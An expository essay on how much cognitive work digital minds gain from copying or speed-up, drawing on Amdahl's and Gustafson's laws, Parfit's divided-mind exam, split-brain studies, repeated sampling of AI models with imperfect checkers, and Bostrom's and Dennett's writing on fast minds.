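# Digital minds run in many copies or at high speed: gains in cognitive work and their limits

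## What it means to copy a mind or speed it up

A digital mind is software that either is a mind or does a mind's cognitive work. The term covers both emulations and AI models. An emulation, or em, is hypothetical, and engineers would make one by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it. An AI model is a program like those behind today's chatbots, and its abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

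Digital minds are software, so anyone with enough hardware could run many copies at once, or run each copy faster on faster hardware. A running copy of an AI model is called an instance, and all instances of a model start from the same weights. A mind's speed factor is the number of seconds of thinking, at human pace, that it does in one second of clock time. A mind with a speed factor of 10 gets through ten hours of subjective time (time measured by how much thinking it has done) in one hour on the clock.

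We can ask how much useful work copying a mind or speeding it up would bring without settling whether such minds are conscious. A proof can be correct, or a warning early, whether or not the system that produced it experiences anything.

### Which of these minds exist

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the standard account of emulation, in which researchers would scan one brain in fine detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave, on suitable hardware, much as that brain would have. A simulation only has to match the outward results, while an emulation also has to reproduce their inner causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never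 mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom called brain emulation "only a theoretical technology", and for human brains it still is. Complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human volume mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. That is less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, that of a male fruit fly.

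Even a complete map of a brain's wiring is far from a copy of a mind. After the fly map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, and the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map records how many synapses join each pair of neurons. It leaves out the synapses' strengths and delays and the cells' electrical properties, so anyone who runs it as a simulation must guess or fit these values.

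AI models, by contrast, already run in very large numbers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, put the capacity of OpenAI's hardware at about 7 million human-equivalent workers, counting only tasks that the models could do. The 90% interval is wide, from 400,000 to around 300 million, largely because nobody knows how to convert a model's output into human work. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the model's output would match that of 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which would lower the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million.

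In August 2026 OpenAI offered selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard rate (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Epoch AI's figure for human thinking is about 8 tokens per second, so 750 would be a speed factor of roughly 90. That is probably too high. If GPT-5.6 Sol used as many tokens on software tasks as GPT-5 did, its speed factor on them would be somewhere between 3 and 27.

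Claims about copied or sped-up emulations rest on reasoning from assumptions, while anyone with access to an AI model can test claims about its instances.

### Four kinds of cognitive work

Whether copying a mind or speeding it up helps depends a good deal on the work. Gathering information by reading, searching, observing or asking people is easy to divide among copies, since each can read a different book without waiting for the others. It also depends on bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second, so a faster mind still has to wait for a slow source.

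Learning changes a mind so that it can do things it could not do before. What one copy learns stays with that copy unless it is transferred to the others, and combining what different copies have learned is a separate, difficult problem.

Monitoring means watching for an event and noticing it soon enough to act. Usually nothing happens, so the number of places being watched matters a great deal, and speed matters mainly just after something goes wrong. The first use OpenAI suggests for the faster service is incident response, where the model reads logs and recent code changes while a system is still down.

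Solving a problem means using what one already has to find an answer, such as a proof, a design or a diagnosis. Some problems allow many independent attempts, while others require a series of steps that each depend on the result of the one before.

Most real jobs mix these kinds of work. A physician with a puzzling case reads about the symptoms, monitors the patient, works out a diagnosis and is better prepared for the next similar case. A thousand copies of that physician could do the reading very quickly, but it is much less clear that they would reach the diagnosis a thousand times sooner.

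### Sotala's survey of advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) gives the most systematic early list of what a mind might gain from being digital. It covers emulations, which Sotala calls "uploads", and artificial general intelligence, both hypothetical in 2012. Five of the advantages relate to copies and speed.

The simplest change is to increase a mind's serial speed. A mind on hardware that executes each step twice as fast would think twice as many thoughts in the same time. Even a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month of thinking over a year. Copying is nearly as simple. A digital mind that has already learned its trade can be duplicated for the price of the hardware to run it, whereas a person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work.

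Sotala uses "parallel power" to mean more processing side by side within one mind. This could work like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision, though it might not make the mind any faster. Sotala's evidence is that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence, among humans and across species. This is fairly weak support, because a large brain has grown and learned as a whole, and a finished mind might not be able to use processors added later.

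The remaining two advantages are better communication and the transfer of skills. People misunderstand one another partly because they attach somewhat different concepts to the same word. Copies would share their concepts, at least at first, and digital minds could also exchange far more information per second than speech allows. If skills come in separable modules, one mind could master a skill and transfer it to all the others.

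According to Sotala, parallel power, better communication and the transfer of skills all depend, to differing degrees, on minds being easy to understand and modify. Serial speed and copying need only the hardware.

This condition is hardest for emulations to meet. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that one could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, given enough data about its parts and the local rules by which they change. If that is right, engineers might well be able to copy and speed up the first emulations but have little idea how to edit them. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom writes that swapping memories directly requires a standard format, which first-generation emulations would lack. AI models meet the condition more easily because their instances share a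 format from the start, and further training can change the weights that every later instance runs on, though it is harder to extract one skill without affecting the rest.

Sotala also compares digital minds with human organisations, which already gain parallel power by adding people but cannot gain serial speed. No organisation is therefore comparable to a mind with a speed factor of a thousand. A thousand copies, however, are something like a very large and unusually uniform staff, and much of what is true of large staffs should hold for them.

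### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

How much a larger staff helps depends on how much of the work its members can do at the same time, because sequential steps must wait for one another. Amdahl (1967) made a similar argument about computers, against the fashion for linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for moving and managing data, and this work appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that, however fast the rest became, the whole machine could run only five to seven times faster than an ordinary sequential one.

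Amdahl's paper contains no equations, and the formula that bears the name is a later statement of the argument. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a task, and that a fraction *f* of the task can be divided. With *n* workers, the divisible part takes *f*/*n* and the serial part still takes 1 − *f*. The speedup is the old time over the new:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 90% of a task can be divided among copies, 100 copies need 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, which is about 9 times faster. Adding more copies can't make the work more than 10 times faster, because the 10% that can't be divided still takes as long as before.

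| Share of the task that can be divided | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

These figures assume that dividing the task and combining the results adds no overhead, which is rarely true. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance. For a group of minds, the serial part would include understanding the assignment, deciding who does what, and combining the answers into one.

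Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to contradict Amdahl's formula. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors ran three physics programs whose serial share was 0.4 to 0.8%. The formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for programs with that serial share, but Gustafson's team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

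The explanation is that Gustafson's team had not held the problem fixed. People who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem, such as a finer grid or more time steps, and the serial part hardly grows when they do. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the enlarged job. If *s′* and *p′* are the serial and parallel shares of the time on the parallel machine, and *N* is the number of processors, then:

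scaled speedup = *s′* + *p′* × *N*

If 100 copies work for one hour and a tenth of that hour is serial, they do work that would take one copy 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 hours. This is consistent with Amdahl's law. The serial tenth of an hour is only about 0.1% of the total work, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 90.

Which result applies depends on whether there is more of the same work worth doing. A literature search can always take in more papers, and a security team can nearly always find another system to watch, so Gustafson's result tends to apply to gathering and monitoring. Amdahl's result applies when a patient needs a diagnosis by noon, because diagnosing other patients in the meantime doesn't help that patient. Either result could apply to learning, depending on how much of what the copies learn can be combined.

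### What a higher speed factor shortens

A faster mind can meet some deadlines that extra copies cannot, because speed also shortens the serial part of a task. Suppose a task takes one hour of serial thinking and nine hours of work that can be divided. Ten copies at human pace finish in 1.9 hours, and 100 copies still need more than an hour. One mind running at 10 times human speed finishes in one hour, and at 100 times human speed it finishes in six minutes.

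Copying a mind and speeding it up can be compared fairly if they cost about the same. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above human. They think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware, because computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. For emulations, this is inferred from the speed of the components, and moving data between them may be harder. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the links between processors now limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain more than processing power does. Even simplified simulations at that scale are difficult to run in real time.

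There is also a part of most tasks that no speed factor touches. A mind often has to wait for something outside it, such as a laboratory result, a reply from a person or a program that has to finish running. If *w* is the time spent waiting, *s* the serial thinking and *p* the thinking that can be divided, then *n* copies with a speed factor of *k* need:

time = *w* + *s*/*k* + *p*/(*kn*)

If the ten-hour task above also requires an hour of waiting for a laboratory, it takes eleven hours in all. A single mind with a speed factor of 100 then finishes in 1.1 hours, and a hundred such minds together finish in about 1.01. The speedup can never exceed 11 because the waiting limits it, just as serial work did in Amdahl's argument. For a mind at that speed, the hour of waiting is more than four days of subjective time.

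Some waits can overlap. If a project needs ten independent laboratory results and ten benches are free, researchers can start all ten experiments together and wait once. If each experiment depends on the outcome of the one before, they must wait ten times, no matter how many minds work on the project or how fast they think.

AI developers have already run into this limit. A coding agent, an AI model that uses software tools to do programming tasks, works in a loop. It uses a tool to search files, make an edit or run a test, then uses the result to select the next step. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* reports that when the company prepared to raise generation speed from about 65 tokens per second to over 1,000, the interface that carried requests and results back and forth became the bottleneck.

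Suppose, for example, that the model writes 650 tokens and then waits two seconds for a test. At 65 tokens per second, the step takes 12 seconds, a sixth of it waiting. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes 2.65 seconds, three quarters of it waiting. The model writes about fifteen times as fast but finishes the step only about four and a half times as fast. OpenAI's remedy was to keep a connection open and send only what was new at each turn. According to its documentation page *WebSocket Mode*, this made runs with twenty or more tool calls up to roughly 40% faster from start to finish.

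## Parfit's physics exam: dividing one mind to try two methods

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a student who divides his mind to try two methods at once. In this case, which Parfit calls My Physics Exam, the student has fifteen minutes left for the last question. He can think of two ways to tackle it and doesn't know which is more likely to work. He divides his mind for ten minutes, tries one calculation in each half, and then reunites his mind to write out the better result. Speaks (2018) quotes the case in full in *Personal identity and division*.

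*How to Analyze (Intentional) Consciousness in Terms of Meta-Belief and Temporal Awareness* retells the case of a student who has a device that disconnects the two hemispheres of his brain when he raises his eyebrows and reconnects them when he raises them again. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and receives the right half of the visual field, and the right hemisphere does the reverse, so each hand writes out a different calculation. In each stream of thought, the student may see his other hand writing, but he isn't aware of doing the thinking behind it.

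In passages quoted in the blog post *A Self Divided* (2005), Parfit says that nobody would experience the division itself. Each stream of consciousness would seem to continue smoothly from the single stream before it, except that half the visual field and the feeling in one arm would disappear. When the halves were reunited, the student would suddenly seem to remember having just worked on two calculations, each without any awareness of the other.

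### The argument about the unity of consciousness

A person is usually aware of several things at once, such as the words on a page and the sound of the wind outside. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit (1987) asks what makes these experiences parts of one consciousness. Most people would probably answer that they all belong to the same person. Parfit calls this answer the Ego Theory when it treats the person as a subject that exists separately from the brain, the body and the experiences.

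The exam is a problem for the Ego Theory because, for ten minutes, one person has all the experiences in both streams. If belonging to one person were enough to unite experiences, the two calculations would form a single stream. They don't, so something else must unite the experiences within each stream. Parfit proposes that each stream has its own single state of awareness, which covers everything in that stream and nothing in the other. This fits what he calls the Bundle Theory, according to which a life is a long series of thoughts and sensations linked by causal relations such as memory, with no further self that has them.

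A defender of the Ego Theory could reply that the student is one person but contains two subjects of experience while his mind is divided. Parfit accepts that his argument does not refute this, but he thinks this reply makes the theory much less plausible. It is easy to believe in subjects of experience if the phrase just means persons, but harder if one person can have two at once.

In the teaching notes *Questions on Parfit, chapters 12 and 13*, Dorr (2006) asks what would stop someone who believes in separate selves from also accepting Parfit's explanation. They could hold that a single state of awareness unites the experiences in each stream, and that a separately existing self has those experiences. These views seem consistent. If so, the exam shows only that we don't need such a self to explain the unity of consciousness, not that no such self exists.

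Parfit's explanation also leads to a regress if the uniting state is itself a conscious judgement about the experiences. That judgement must belong to the stream too, so a further judgement has to unite it with the rest, and so on without end. *How to Analyze (Intentional) Consciousness in Terms of Meta-Belief and Temporal Awareness* avoids the regress by requiring only that the person be disposed to make such a judgement.

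After the exam, Parfit considers a more drastic case, My Division, in which surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body and two people wake up remembering his life. He concludes that he would be neither of them, but that division would be about as good as ordinary survival, because both would be psychologically continuous with him. Speaks supports this with an example in which each transplant has a 60% chance of success. Attempting both transplants instead of one lowers the chance that exactly one person survives from 60% to 48%, so a patient who cared only about strict identity should refuse the second operation. Hardly anyone would refuse it, since it raises the chance that at least one person survives to 84%.

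### What happens when surgeons divide a brain

Parfit based the exam on real patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's hemispheres. Parfit illustrates the effects with a simplified, imaginary test in which a patient looks at the centre of a screen whose left half is red and right half blue. Asked by a message on each half how many colours he can see, the patient writes "only one" with both hands. Asked which colour, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other.

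In the 1960s the psychologists Michael Gazzaniga, Roger Sperry and their colleagues found something similar. When an object appeared in the left half of a patient's visual field, the patient would say he had seen nothing but pick out the correct object with his left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, but did not know why. In another test, experimenters flashed a digit on the left, and Joe identified it by guessing aloud while his left hand pointed up or down. This looks like two minds communicating over a very slow channel, although Joe may have known the digit and only had trouble saying it.

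Later experiments made it less clear that these patients have two separate minds. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can detect and locate a flash anywhere in the visual field and respond with either hand or in words. Their performance often depends heavily on which side an image appears, but little or not at all on which hand they respond with. They also behave normally in everyday life and say they feel unchanged.

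The review gives three possible explanations for this remaining unity. Connections below the cortex survive the operation and may carry information between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Finally, the hemispheres may pass each other cues through tiny movements of the eyes or face. These mechanisms could let two minds coordinate, but they are also compatible with one mind that receives its information in pieces. The researchers who wrote the review came from both sides of the dispute and agreed that the evidence could not yet settle whether such patients have one stream of consciousness or two.

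Theories of consciousness also disagree here. Integrated information theory implies two conscious subjects, because each hemisphere integrates far more information internally than it exchanges with the other. Recurrent processing theory allows for a single mind with experiences it cannot combine or report. The debate continues. In 2026, *Hemispheric disparity theory* proposed that the mind only appears unified, even in people with an intact corpus callosum.

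It matters more for the exam whether two disconnected hemispheres can do more work than a connected brain, and on some simple tasks they can. People normally take much longer to make two visual choices at once, one with each hand, than to make one. Gazzaniga and Sperry (1966), in *Simultaneous double discrimination response following brain bisection*, found that split-brain patients made both choices as fast as one. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* reports that patients also searched a display twice as fast as other people when the items were split evenly between the two sides, but that only the left hemisphere could limit its search to the relevant items.

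The most impressive result came from a memory test. The experimenters showed a grid on each side of a screen and moved an X through four cells of each grid. If the two patterns differed, people with intact brains did no better than chance at recalling either one. A split-brain patient known as J.W. did as well with different patterns as with identical ones. In *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*, Gazzaniga (1987) explains that intact brains merged the two patterns into one large problem, while each of J.W.'s hemispheres had only a small one.

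However, Gazzaniga concludes from a further experiment that the hemispheres draw on one fixed pool of resources, which the surgery doesn't enlarge. One hemisphere learned a list of ten words while the other learned a list of two, ten or twenty. Recognition of the ten-word list was worse when the other list was longer. The evidence is from two patients, and for one of them the effect was not statistically significant.

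Most split-brain patients also show little cognitive capacity in the right hemisphere, and Parfit says the weaker half has roughly the language ability of a three-year-old. His student needs two halves that can each do university physics, and real brains don't seem to divide that way.

### Two methods, two answers

Suppose that in ten minutes the first method would give the right answer with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, and that whether one works has no bearing on the other. Both fail with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

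1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 40%, this comes to 70%. An undivided student with time for only one method would choose the first and have a 50% chance.

But 70% is the chance that at least one calculation is right, and the student can hand in only one answer. Both calculations are right 20% of the time, exactly one is right 50% of the time, and both are wrong 30% of the time. If he tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, he would hand in a right answer only 45% of the time, less often than if he used the first method alone. If *c* is his chance of picking the right answer when only one is right, his overall chance is 0.2 + 0.5*c*, so dividing beats using the first method alone only if *c* is above 60%.

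The five minutes Parfit leaves at the end are therefore valuable. The student can use them to check the units, try a simple special case or put the answer back into the original equations.

The sum also assumes that the methods fail independently. If the student has misread the question, both calculations will probably be wrong. In the worst case, the second method works only on questions the first would have solved anyway, so it adds nothing.

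Each half of a divided brain may also think less well than the whole. If each half has only 60% of the whole mind's chance of success with its method, the chances fall from 50% and 40% to 30% and 24%. The chance of at least one right answer is then about 47%, so the student would have done better to stay undivided, even if he could always recognise a right answer.

For two equally good methods we can work out exactly how much ability the halves must keep. Let each half have a fraction *r* of the whole mind's chance *p*. Dividing pays if 1 − (1 − *rp*)² is greater than *p*, which means:

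*r* > (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*

For dividing to help, *r* need only be just over 50% if a method hardly ever works, but it must be above 59% if *p* is 50% and above 76% if *p* is 90%. Dividing therefore looks most attractive on hard questions, although half a mind may also lose the most ability on them.

Copying a digital mind avoids this loss. Two copies of an emulated student would each have all of the student's knowledge and working memory, so *p* and *q* would stay at 50% and 40%. Running both copies at full speed would take twice the hardware. If they shared the original's hardware, each would run at about half speed and get only five minutes of subjective time. This would be much like the fixed pool in Gazzaniga's experiments.

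The extra hardware could instead run one student at twice the speed. He would have twenty subjective minutes in ten minutes of clock time, enough to try both methods in turn. If the first clearly worked, he could skip the second. If it failed, he could use what he had learned when trying the second. With two methods, speed seems at least as good as copying. Copies become more useful when there are more methods than one mind could try in the time available, even at its highest speed.

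### Many attempts and a way to choose

With *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a method works one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, and a hundred attempts almost always produce one.

People do this routinely with AI models by giving a model the same question many times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers call this repeated sampling, and they use "coverage" to mean the share of questions with at least one right attempt.

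Coverage usually rises more slowly than the formula suggests, because some questions are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on competition mathematics problems. Its average success rate was 27%, which would give 96% coverage at ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The coverage estimated from its success rate on each problem was 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a model that solved two thirds of the problems 40% of the time and the rest never would also average 27%, but its coverage couldn't rise above 67% however often it tried.

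Then someone has to choose which attempt to submit. If nobody can tell the attempts apart and one is picked at random, the chance of success is just *p* again, and the other attempts were wasted. Suppose instead that a checker passes right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, and that we submit one of the passed answers at random. Each attempt is both right and passed with probability *a* = *tp*, and it is passed at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Iyengar proves that for a single question:

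success = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of passed answers that are right, which doesn't change with more attempts. The second is the chance that the checker passes at least one answer, which approaches 1 as attempts accumulate. The table applies the formula to a method that works 10% of the time. Both imperfect checkers pass 90% of right answers.

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that passes 1% of wrong answers | Checker that passes 10% of wrong answers |
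| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 59% | 43% |
| 100 | over 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 91% | 50% |

Because there are nine wrong answers for every right one, a checker that passes a tenth of the wrong answers will pass about as many wrong answers as right ones.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured much the same pattern in a model with about a billion weights, which answered each of 512 school mathematics questions 32 times. A single attempt was right 21% of the time. With a perfect checker choosing among the 32 answers, the figure rose to 77%, the share of questions with at least one right answer. It fell to 53% when the experimenters reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, and to 29% when they reversed 30%. A checker that tested only whether answers had the right format scored 21%, no better than a single attempt.

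If no checker is available, the simplest substitute is to take the most common answer. In the same experiment, this majority vote reached 46%. It works when right answers tend to match and wrong ones vary, but extra votes don't help if the model usually makes the same mistake. In Iyengar's data, majority voting on the competition problems stayed near 43% while coverage kept rising to 98%.

A better way of choosing can recover many of the right answers that voting misses. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trained a model to choose among attempts at Countdown, a number puzzle. On puzzles with both right and wrong attempts, voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the trained model. Nearly all the improvement was on puzzles where the right answers were in the minority.

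Asking more judges is less reliable. Iyengar finds that about a third of wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. When judges share a blind spot, a majority vote can be worse than a single judge, because voting may increase a wrong answer's chance of passing by a larger factor than a right answer's.

No checker can help if every attempt is wrong. This was the case for most of the remaining failures in the main software experiment of *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), which used SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. More attempts of the same sort may not help much either. Parfit's student has an advantage because he starts with two different methods.

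A model could also use the extra work to criticise and revise its first attempt, somewhat like the fast student who learns from a failed method. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared two such techniques with repeated sampling in small models (1.5 to 7 billion weights), and repeated sampling did better for the same number of tokens. Larger models may well be better at learning from their mistakes.

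### Putting the halves back together

Parfit assumes that the student remembers both calculations as soon as his hemispheres reconnect. Surgeons can't rejoin a corpus callosum they have cut, so no split-brain patient has tested this. Animals that can sleep with one hemisphere at a time provide a hint. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, report that the hemisphere that slept doesn't remember what happened during its sleep until both have been awake together. Memories seem able to cross later, but perhaps not instantly.

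The connection may not have to be very large. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one who still had about a centimetre of it. He showed no sign of disconnection on any of their tests, while the other three did. The researchers had expected him to combine only visual information across the hemispheres. But he had lived with the narrow connection for nearly six years before the first test, so his brain had plenty of time to adapt.

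Sotala and Valpola consider how to join two minds that were never halves of one brain. They call this coalescence and describe its simplest form as a split-brain operation in reverse. The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, and they think joining two people would take at least millions of connections, while an implant they cite from 2006 had 96 electrodes. They expect the joined brains to share their knowledge but to have only one focus of attention, so the new mind could no longer follow two calculations at once. If someone later cut the connection, each mind would lose access to the other's knowledge.

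To keep several trains of thought going with a shared memory, they propose an exocortex, an artificial extension that would work as part of the brain and could connect to other people's. Each side would first have to learn from experience what the other's signals mean. They compare this to learning a new skill or recovering from a brain injury, and expect it to take at least days, and more likely months or years.

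Parfit's student could skip this stage, because his hemispheres learned each other's signals long ago and would be unlikely to forget them in ten minutes. Two emulations copied from one student ten minutes earlier should be able to skip it too. Their wiring would be almost identical, so a signal would probably mean nearly the same thing in both. Sotala and Valpola point out that connecting two emulated brains on the same computer may be no different from adding a connection within one of them. After years apart, the copies would no longer be so similar, and *A Self Divided* compares reuniting them that late to merging two strangers.

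Engineers could instead join the memories without connecting the running minds, by recording how each copy's synapses had changed since the division and applying both sets of changes to the original. If the same synapse had changed differently in each copy, the engineers would need a rule for combining the changes. Averaging, which people already use on the weights of AI models, might damage both memories. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether memories can be transferred without also transferring values and goals, and what would keep a merged mind sane.

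The advantage of a real merger is that nobody has to know in advance what is worth sharing. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist and a physicist whose fields have a deep similarity that only someone with both kinds of knowledge would notice, so neither would think to explain the relevant part to the other. In the exam, one half of the student might find an approximation that it doesn't need but that would make the other half's calculation work, and the reunited student could spot this at once.

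The alternative is for each mind to leave a written report. Parfit has a case for this too, which Speaks also quotes. Certain sleeping pills leave a person awake for an hour but erase all memory of the second half. Suppose that during this half-hour Parfit solves a practical problem and decides what to do. Because he won't remember the decision, he has to write himself a letter, as he would to somebody else, and put it where he is bound to find it. Parfit had taken such pills, and he once found a letter like this under his razor, with no memory of writing it.

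A report leaves out most of the thinking behind it. At the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI assumes for human thought, ten minutes of thinking comes to 3,800 words, and a 200-word letter can hold about a twentieth of that. This hardly matters for the exam, because the two hands have already written out both calculations. Anyone who understands physics could read them and choose between them, so the student could get his mark without reuniting his mind. Repeated sampling works the same way, with a checker that usually has only the text of each attempt.

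The student would lose more at the next exam. He could learn from a letter which method had worked and what the steps were, but he would not have practiced finding them or remember which wrong steps had looked promising.

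## A mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a human

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers emulations that run thousands or even a million times faster than people. He calls this "speed superintelligence", meaning a mind that can do everything a human intellect can, only much faster. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

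These figures are about right. A book that takes a person eight hours to read would take the emulation 2.9 seconds. A four-hour afternoon would give it 40,000 subjective hours, or about four and a half years including nights and weekends, roughly the length of a PhD. At a million times human speed, eight hours would give an emulation 913 subjective years.

Bostrom then imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the emulation watches fall "over the course of several hours". That is too long, because a cup that falls 0.8 metres reaches the floor in √(2 × 0.8 / 9.8) = 0.40 seconds, or 67 minutes of subjective time at a speed factor of 10,000. It would have to fall almost six metres to take three subjective hours. An hour or so is little time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap, as Bostrom suggests the emulation could, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

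Talking to people would feel extremely slow to the emulation. If a friend speaks 160 words a minute, each word takes about an hour of the emulation's subjective time, and a one-minute wait for a reply feels like a week. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of thinking and the answers to ten questions. Human colleagues answer the questions one after another, taking a minute for each. The emulation does the thinking in six minutes and spends ten minutes waiting. Doubling its speed would only cut the total from 16 minutes to 13.

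### Dennett on minds that are too slow

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, asked what a mind loses if it is too slow. He was replying to John Searle, who had argued that running a program can never by itself give a machine a mind, because a program only manipulates symbols according to formal rules. Dennett thought the right program could give a machine a mind, but only if the machine ran it fast enough.

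One of Dennett's examples comes from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent creatures in a two-dimensional world. A critic objected that such creatures could not have brains, because in two dimensions you cannot wire each of five things to all the others without wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore have any number of connections, but it would be slow, and a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to react is not intelligent in any practical sense.

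Dennett then compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other. The slow one might be made of beer cans tied together with string, an example he borrows from Searle. Both compute the same function, but only the fast machine could guide a body through the real world. For this reason, Dennett thinks we may call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one. The speed that matters is relative to the surroundings, so if every event that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, the creature could think a hundred times more slowly without being any worse off.

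This is convincing for work with external deadlines, such as driving or monitoring a patient. It is much less convincing for a proof, which is just as correct if it takes a million times longer. The slow twin could also play excellent chess by post if its opponent were willing to wait. Whether or not we call it a mind, it can do some cognitive work, and delay matters more for some of the four kinds of work than for others.

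Dennett denies that speed above some critical level has a mysterious effect of its own, though he does not discuss minds that are much faster than their surroundings. A mind that is already fast enough to drive safely in traffic would drive only a little better if it were a thousand times faster. It would gain mainly from the extra thinking it could do between events.

A fast mind can also wait for a slow one, which is an advantage because the slow mind cannot hurry to keep up. But waiting can be difficult: at a speed factor of 10,000, a friend's twenty-word sentence takes about 21 subjective hours, and an emulation with an ordinary human memory might well forget how it began. The emulation could record the sentence and play it back at a comfortable pace, or its operators could slow it down for the conversation. At human speed it would have no advantage while talking, though it could speed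 up again to think about its reply.

If relative speed is what counts, people could also lose abilities without changing. Someone who trades shares by hand is no slower than traders were fifty years ago, but can't compete with software that reacts in a fraction of a millisecond. If fast minds caused most of the events people have to respond to, people would be in much the same position as the machine made of beer cans.

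Dennett was willing to bet a considerable sum that anything as quick and clever as the robot C3PO in *Star Wars* would have an organic brain controlling it. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the time. Four of Nvidia's A100 chips, released in 2020, can together perform more than 10¹⁵. Dennett would have lost his bet, at least for conversation, because AI models can now hold a spoken conversation in real time. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes one from OpenAI that listens and speaks simultaneously.

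His reason for making it could still apply to emulations. He suggested that each neuron might use the molecules inside it to compute, in which case a faithful simulation would need far more than 10¹⁵ operations per second. Another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him that neurons could not take advantage of their molecules' speed, because the results would have to diffuse slowly through the cell. Dennett admitted that his argument was "inconclusive at best". But if he was right about neurons, the first emulations might have speed factors well below 1.

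### Vinge's dog

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge questioned whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought a mind could be superhuman in a much stronger sense than a sped-up human-level mind would be. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers likewise treats speed and intelligence as independent, so that speeding up a mind without otherwise changing it doesn't make it more intelligent.

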